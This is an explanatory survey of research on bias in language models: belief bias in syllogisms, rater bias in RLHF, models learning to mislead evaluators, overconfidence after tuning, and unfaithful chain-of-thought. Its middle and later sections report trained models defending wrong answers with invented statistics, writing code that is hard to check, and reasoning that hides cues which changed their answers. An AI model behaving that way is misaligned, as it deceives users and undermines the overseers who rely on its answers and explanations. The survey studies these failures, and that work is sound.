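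Both arguments have the same invalid form as the one about the nurses and the flu vaccine: all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C. Rubies are a counterexample, since all diamonds are gems and some gems are rubies, but no diamond is a ruby. The argument about diamonds is more tempting than the one about zint because some diamonds are transparent, and a person who accepts it for that reason shows belief bias.

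### Belief bias in people and models

In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from pairs of premises. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

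Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments, in case models had seen the old ones in training, and gave them to both people and language models. Both groups were more accurate when believable conclusions followed from the premises and unbelievable ones did not, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed. Two of the base models, Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M, relied more on believability than on logic.

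The two instruction-tuned models in the study were not consistently more or less biased than the base models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from pretraining. Models may copy the biased inferences that people write down, or they may learn to favour believable statements because most of the text they predict is believable.

### Bias scores before and after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared base models directly with their tuned versions. For each model they calculated

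bias score = accuracy on real-world arguments − accuracy on nonsense arguments

The paper defines one score for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. The real-world arguments have believable conclusions in the first score and unbelievable conclusions in the second, so judging by believability would give the right answer in both. If a model rejects 90% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 40% of the invalid nonsense arguments, its score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the content made no difference.

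| Model | Tuning | Score, valid arguments | Score, invalid arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model had higher bias scores than its base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF each introduce or amplify bias. The evidence is stronger for instruction tuning, because Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had no other tuning. The evidence for RLHF is the rise in bias from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to rule out other causes.

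It's also unclear what the scores for invalid arguments measure. By the paper's definition, accepting more invalid nonsense raises a model's score, but the paper says a larger Flan-T5 scored lower because it accepted more invalid nonsense. That explanation would make sense if the scores instead compared how often models accepted nonsense and how often they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about diamonds. Either comparison would show that content affects a model's judgement, but only the one with believable conclusions would measure the error Evans found most common.

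### Whether the base models were unbiased

A score near zero doesn't show that a model reasons without bias. A model that guesses at random is right half the time on both real-world and nonsense arguments, so it scores 0. A model that always answers "valid" also scores 0.

The base models may have been close to this. Itzhak and colleagues found that among the three GPT-3 models, the more accurate ones were also more biased, which makes the base model the least accurate. A later paper from the group reports that two base models, T5 and OLMo, scored 23.0% and 28.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing among the four options would give 25%. These scores suggest that neither model could reliably use a question to choose an answer, though they don't measure logical ability.

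The researchers also tested the models differently, letting tuned models write an answer but comparing the probabilities that base models gave to a fixed set of answers. This difference in format doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the base models' belief-bias scores stayed low when the prompt included examples.

Tuning can make a model both more accurate and more biased. Suppose a base model guesses and so rejects half of all invalid arguments. After tuning, it rejects 90% of those with unbelievable conclusions and 60% of those with nonsense terms like "zint" and "thade". It is now more accurate on both kinds, but its bias score, the difference between the two rejection rates, has risen from 0 to 0.3. Lampinen and colleagues found belief bias in base models that were sensitive to logical structure, which suggests that the smaller base models seemed unbiased largely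 because they couldn't do the task.

A fairly accurate model can still have a high bias score. GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any of the GPT-3 models, but its bias score was 0.49 on invalid arguments, compared with 0.07 on valid ones. OpenAI never released GPT-4's base version, so nobody outside the company could measure what tuning had changed.

### Swapping the tuning data

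In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined where the biases come from and found that instruction tuning raised some scores and lowered others. In OLMo-7B, the score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53, while the score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

The tuned OLMo's score of −0.32 means that it accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions 32 percentage points less often than it accepted valid nonsense arguments, so the negative score isn't a sign of low bias. If the score for invalid arguments follows its definition, the model also accepted invalid nonsense arguments 53 points more often than invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A tendency to call nonsense arguments valid could produce both results. Lampinen and colleagues found a strong tendency of this kind in Chinchilla and GPT-3.5. Content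 influences a model with this tendency, but the influence doesn't come from how believable the conclusions are.

To separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, the researchers tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on both models' tuning datasets. OLMo's developers had used Tülu 2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had used Flan, the collection of language tasks. The researchers tuned each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and framing (being swayed by how someone describes a choice).

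They then tested whether models had more similar biases when they shared a base model or when they shared tuning data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of each group are close to one another and far from the other group. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by tuning data, and 0.014 at random. Pretraining therefore mattered more to the biases than tuning data did, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped a great deal. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, tuned by other developers, showed the same pattern.

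The 32 biases included the belief-bias score for valid arguments but not the one for invalid arguments. The table shows the average over the three runs, along with the score of the version each model's developers tuned themselves.

| Base model | Tuned on Tülu 2 | Tuned on Flan | Developers' version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

OLMo's scores stayed negative and T5's stayed positive whichever dataset the researchers used, but the size of the score also depended on the tuning. T5 scored only 0.10 after the researchers tuned it on Flan, compared with 0.50 for its developers' version. To save money, the researchers had used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a small set of added weights.

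The first paper presented the biases as a product of tuning. The second traces their direction mostly to pretraining, even though they appear after tuning, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis traces abilities to pretraining. If that is right, changing the instruction data will do less to remove a bias than the first paper implied. The second paper's conclusion is less certain for invalid arguments, because the swap experiment left out that score, which tuning had raised in every family of models. The experiment also didn't include RLHF, and T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as pretraining text.

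### How SemEval-2026 Task 11 measures the effect

More recent evidence comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. In Task 11 of the 2026 competition, systems had to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether they are plausible. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

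The organisers measured how much a system's accuracy varied across four groups of arguments: valid and believable (VB), valid and unbelievable (VU), invalid and believable (IB), and invalid and unbelievable (IU). With accuracy in per cent,

content effect = ¼ × (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

The differences |VB − VU| and |IB − IU| show how much believability matters. The differences |VB − IB| and |VU − IU| are meant to detect a preference for answering "valid" or "invalid". A total that combines both kinds of difference is hard to interpret, as three extreme cases show.

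| How the system answers | VB | VU | IB | IU | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| "Valid" if the argument is believable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always "valid" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A system that ignores content can therefore have a content effect of 50. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports a real example. A language model extracted the structure of each argument, and Z3, an automatic logic solver, decided whether it was valid. The system was right on about 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones, because an extraction mistake usually makes a valid argument look invalid but rarely makes an invalid one look valid. Its content effect was 26.28, although believability changed its accuracy by less than 4 points.

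The measure also picks up chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what to expect from an unbiased system, one that is equally likely to be right in all four groups. In a finite test its accuracy still differs a little between groups, and because the formula uses absolute differences, these do not cancel. If the probability of a correct answer is a and each group has N arguments, the expected content effect is approximately

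200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

The main English test had only 191 arguments, or about 48 per group, so even an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.3.

### Whether the effect persists

The systems in the competition fall into two broad types. Some use a language model to judge the argument directly. Others are hybrids, which use a language model to translate the argument into logical notation and a conventional program to judge it.

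Kartáč and colleagues tested both approaches with Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model. In the hybrid version, the model translated the premises and conclusion one at a time to reduce the influence of the argument as a whole. A theorem prover then decided whether the conclusion followed. Akinfaderin and Diallo instead combined five classifiers built from Llama 4 and Qwen3 models, and used Z3 only when the five split three to two. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of those cases.

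Other teams fine-tuned their models. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Flan-T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, on syllogisms in ordinary language; some versions also used logical notation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real things, so that it could learn the form without the content. They list preference tuning with DPO among the methods that didn't help.

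The last column of the table shows what the formula for an unbiased system gives for each system's accuracy and test size. The results for Qwen3 4B come from 500 training examples that Kartáč and colleagues set aside, and those for the five classifiers come from repeated tests on about 190 arguments.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Expected without bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 84.2% | 14.7 | 3.7 |
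| Qwen3 4B with a prover | 95.8% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5, ordinary language | 93.2% | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Five classifiers | 93.4% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Five classifiers with Z3 | 94.3% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on placeholders | 96.3% | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Qwen3 4B on its own was clearly affected by something other than logic, and so was Flan-T5. Most of Flan-T5's mistakes came from accepting invalid arguments and misjudging plausible ones, which is the pattern belief bias would produce. For the other systems, the content effect is about what an unbiased system would get by chance. Akinfaderin and Diallo credit Z3 with reducing the content effect by 16%, from 3.39 to 2.85, but a difference that small could easily be noise. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in the English task had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system.

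A hybrid can remove the effect entirely on this task. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score by extracting the form of each syllogism and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Such a table works because traditional syllogisms, unlike most arguments, always have two premises and a few fixed sentence types. We also can't infer much about the language model inside a hybrid from the hybrid's success. When Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B judge the translated formulas itself, its accuracy was 79.2% and its content effect was 20.2, both worse than when given the English. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as names, so the notation didn't hide the content.

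Errors in the data also limit what the scores can show. Of the 21 mistakes that the hybrid system made on the 500 examples, Kartáč and colleagues attributed ten to wrong labels. One of these examples had the premises that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals. The conclusion that no bird can fly follows from them, but the dataset labelled it invalid. The organisers seem to have corrected such errors in the test set.

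These results suggest that the effect persists in small models but that suitable training or an external prover can reduce it to a level this test can't detect. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, because the organisers encouraged teams to use open ones. A model that judges syllogisms well may still lack related skills. A 2026 study listed by MCML, a research centre in Munich, found that conventional instruction-tuned models did well at judging validity but much worse at constructing countermodels, counterexamples like the one about rubies. Recent reasoning-tuned models did well at both.

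*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that the relationship between a model's internal representations of validity and plausibility predicts the size of its content effect. Separating these representations reduced the effect and improved accuracy. This suggests that models with a content effect have some representation of validity but mix it with world knowledge.

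### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

If raters have belief bias, RLHF can reward a model for sharing it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a remedy for cognitive biases in general, which is to give less weight to comparisons that probably reflect a bias. They change the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(w × (r(y) − r(y′))), with w = sigmoid(k(θ − D))

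D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The constants θ and k set where the weight w starts to fall and how steeply. When w is close to zero, the formula gives each choice a probability near 50% whatever the scores are, so the comparison has little influence on the reward model.

Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A choice with a 90% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.02, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.95. If three raters prefer a biased answer and one prefers the unbiased answer, the three initially influence the reward model with a combined weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the one. The estimated chance of bias depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps a high weight even on a question that misleads most people.

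Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to expose 29 biases. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer in a set proportion of comparisons, trained reward models on these choices, and then used them to tune Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the tuned model chose the unbiased answer. Before tuning, Mistral 7B chose it 42.4% of the time.

| Biased to unbiased choices | Ordinary reward model | Weighted comparisons |
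| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training almost eliminated unbiased answers when biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one. Giving the comparisons different weights made unbiased answers more common than they were before training. Giving every comparison the same lower weight didn't help, which makes sense because a constant weight only changes the scale of the scores.

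The method depends on how well the judging model recognises a bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, weighting increased the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The judge also needed human labels for 20 examples of each bias, so that the researchers could reverse its verdicts on any bias it usually misjudged.

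No real raters took part, and belief bias in syllogisms was not among the biases tested. This bias may be especially difficult for the method, because the judge would have to notice that an argument is invalid even though its conclusion is believable. A judge with the same bias as the raters would give full weight to their mistakes. A theorem prover could replace the judge, but only for answers that have a formal version.

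## Answers that people judge correct and answers that are correct

A believable conclusion or a confident tone can hide a gap in an argument. People who rate a model's answers often have no answer key and little time, so they judge partly by how an answer sounds. If training rewards their approval, a model can learn to produce answers that they rate higher without getting more answers right.

### Assertive wording

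In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another checked for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, much more than factual errors or misreported sources did.

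The crowdworkers also struggled to judge one quality at a time. The researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt, which is irrelevant but no more likely than usual to contain false statements or contradict itself. The crowdworkers marked more false statements and contradictions in these responses than in others.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They also checked a sample of responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

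| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misreported source, crowdworkers | Misreported source, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer, even though the crowdworkers had been told to look facts up. The researchers checked only 300 responses for each kind of error, or about 60 per version if they divided them evenly, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain by chance, although the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

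Assertiveness and rated quality were correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better responses may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar quality ratings. The models also differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence about RLHF's effect on assertiveness.

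### Copying a style

Instruction fine-tuning can produce a similar gap between ratings and accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA base models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's responses, many from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

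On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on tests of general knowledge and programming didn't improve either. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. The share of responses with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the tuned model did the same 81% of the time, up from 13%.

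One example prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's response was mostly correct, but the researchers judged the imitation model's completely inaccurate.

The crowdworkers didn't rate the answers to Natural Questions, so the study can't show how often they approved false answers. The test also requires an exact match with a reference, which penalises wordy answers, as DROP did with InstructGPT, so some of the fall may come from format. Fine-tuning on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the two scores to 22 and 27, but that training teaches both facts and brevity.

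### Approval without accuracy

Testing whether RLHF itself widens the gap between judged and actual correctness requires comparing the same model before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and separates correctness from human approval and training reward. Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges an answer right. The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for human approval during training.

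They used two tasks. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the text available. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

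For the questions about texts, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people had tested programs in a pilot study, which was with an average of 2.4 simple cases per program. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. It correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

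The researchers trained the models with PPO, and the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
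| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures in each row concern the same problems. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

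Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on texts the model wrote before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs, so the increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments suggest that RLHF made some wrong answers more coherent, which removed one of the signs by which evaluators had recognised them. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but at first the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The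 model had also sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, whereas after training it argued consistently for the wrong answer, with subtler fallacies.

The programs also became harder to check. In one case, the earlier program was structured clearly enough for an evaluator to spot a missing condition. The later program's logic was so tangled that the evaluator relied on three test cases, and the program passed all three. But it passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's own tests for that problem, while the earlier program passed 58.1%.

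Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The models were then correct more often, and approval of their wrong outputs increased much less. On the questions about texts, their arguments generally became unconvincing, because the reward depended only on which answer they chose.

### The critique

The paper presents these results as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 blog post for the conference that published the paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the models they trained with the original code chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

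They traced this to missing information. During training, the code cut off each text after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened texts and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. For 86–88% of the questions, GPT-4o judged that it did not. A model that guessed on these questions and answered all the others correctly would score about 57%.

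The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the text. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and little incentive to look for it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model argue before it chose an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

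Because they had changed several things at once, they then restored the shortened texts and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing information explains most of the difference in what the model learned. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which they take as a sign that the original result was fragile.

This evidence has limits too. The researchers reran only one of the three settings and did no new study with human evaluators. The improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would have found those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training. Training curves in the appendix show accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, but 36% is below chance on questions with two options, which suggests that some responses were incomplete or unreadable. Part of the gain may therefore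 have come from learning the format, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation has the same limit. They also pointed out that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either, although those judges had other help in checking arguments.

The reply is reasonable as a general point about reward models, since real raters can't check every claim in a long report. But the evaluators in this experiment had the text, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgments it was meant to predict. The reply also doesn't justify withholding most of the text from the model being trained. Readers of the paper could hardly have known about either restriction. An appendix table omits the text from the reward models' inputs, but it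 also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of the text.

### What survives

The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who have the means to check them. They are evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as when raters notice only coherence. They don't reliably indicate how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, because there the model and the reward model usually receive the whole prompt.

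There is less reason to doubt the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment. The reward had a different weakness, since it checked each program with only two easy tests. Some real developers may face the same difficulty, since a program can pass every test they think of and still be wrong.

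*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48% from before. It also found more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

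### Confidence before and after tuning

A reader who can't check an answer may ask how sure the model is. This helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

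calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. If a model gives all its answers with 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, the error is 20 percentage points.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities the base version of GPT-4 gave its answers on part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, they matched much less well.

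*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison with six open models, using the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The table gives percentages for the base model and for the tuned model in its usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
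| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points. The chat format added only 2.7 of those points, and the rest appeared even when the researchers ran the tuned models without it.

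### How training raises confidence

The pretraining loss encourages calibration. Suppose that, in a certain kind of context, one continuation follows 70% of the time. If the model gives it probability q, the average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. An overconfident q of 0.99 raises it to 1.39.

RLHF has no such penalty. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that A is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward model scores A one point higher, the formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of A by exp(β).

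| Optimisation strength | Probability of A | Chance that A is right | Accuracy of sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| β = 1 | 86% | 70% | 65% |
| β = 3 | 98% | 70% | 69% |

The model gives the better answer more often, so its accuracy improves, but the probability it assigns to that answer no longer matches the chance that the answer is right. This happens even if no rater prefers a confident tone. If raters do prefer one, the reward model will also give higher scores to confident wording, which makes the problem worse.

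Comparisons of successive training stages fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral 7B base model with two tuned versions and found that the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. But supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, because a model trained on demonstrations that always sound certain learns to sound certain too.

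Much of the error can be corrected afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's probabilities to rescale those of a tuned model. Using a 12-billion-parameter base model lowered GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The tuned model's probabilities were therefore too extreme but still informative.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes had lower calibration error than their base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 but found that tuning made calibration worse. The results may differ because of the questions or how the researchers measured confidence, so the effect of tuning on calibration probably varies by setting.

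### What models say about their confidence

Users of a chat system usually don't see probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The calibration error, averaged over the six models, was 39% for the base versions and 61% for the tuned ones. A model that was completely sure of every option would have an error of 75%, because only one option in four is right. The tuned models came fairly close to this, so they often expressed high confidence in wrong answers.

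The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier response than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

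Current models' stated confidence can still be a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying an author's age and found that, for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or misleading. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence depended more on the choice of model than on the quality of the answer. This was a single unusual task, and confidence may be more informative on questions that resemble the models' training.

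Scoring methods contribute to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero marks as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 marks on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. RLVR that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that it also leaves the model's stated confidence untrained.

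Newer methods add a term to the reward that makes honest confidence pay. A simple version subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average by stating 70%, and 0.30 by stating 100%. Training can only reinforce numbers that the model actually produces, however, so a model that nearly always states 95% gets little practice with lower ones. The penalty also requires a reliable verdict on each answer. A program can supply one for many mathematics problems, but for advice or a long summary the verdict may have to come from the same kind of raters who missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers.

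## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime and mentions that a friend thinks it isn't. The model writes that 91 is not prime because 91 = 7 × 13. This argument is sound. But if the model would have called 91 prime had the friend thought so, then the friend's opinion decided the answer, and the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves this out. A model can already favour an answer before it writes the first step, even when the steps appear before the answer on the page.

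Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid. A model might write that 91 is prime because it is odd and doesn't end in 5. If the model used that rule to reach its answer, the explanation is faithful even though the rule is wrong. A reader can judge validity from the text alone, but faithfulness also depends on the computation that produced the answer.

### Testing with a cue

Nobody can yet trace everything that leads a large model to an answer, so researchers usually test for a single influence. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue's influence.

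*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers Mississippian. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. One response faithfully acknowledges the cue, saying that Mississippian seems to fit best but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another gives an unfaithful explanation, that the Hohokam are associated with the temple-mound builders, and never mentions the professor.

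A second model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. To pass, a response had to say that the professor's opinion had affected the answer, and repeating the opinion was not enough. Some answers change by chance, but adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed only 1–4% of answers, while most cues changed about 10–30%.

### Reasoning models and ordinary tuned models

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary tuned models, which also wrote out their steps before answering. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's reasoning acknowledged a cue that had changed its answer. The last column gives the highest rate among the seven ordinary models for each cue.

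| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | Best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 59 | 68 | 47 | 7 | 13 |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 25 | 35 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 47 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| An earlier example with a wrong label | 25 | 49 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
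| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

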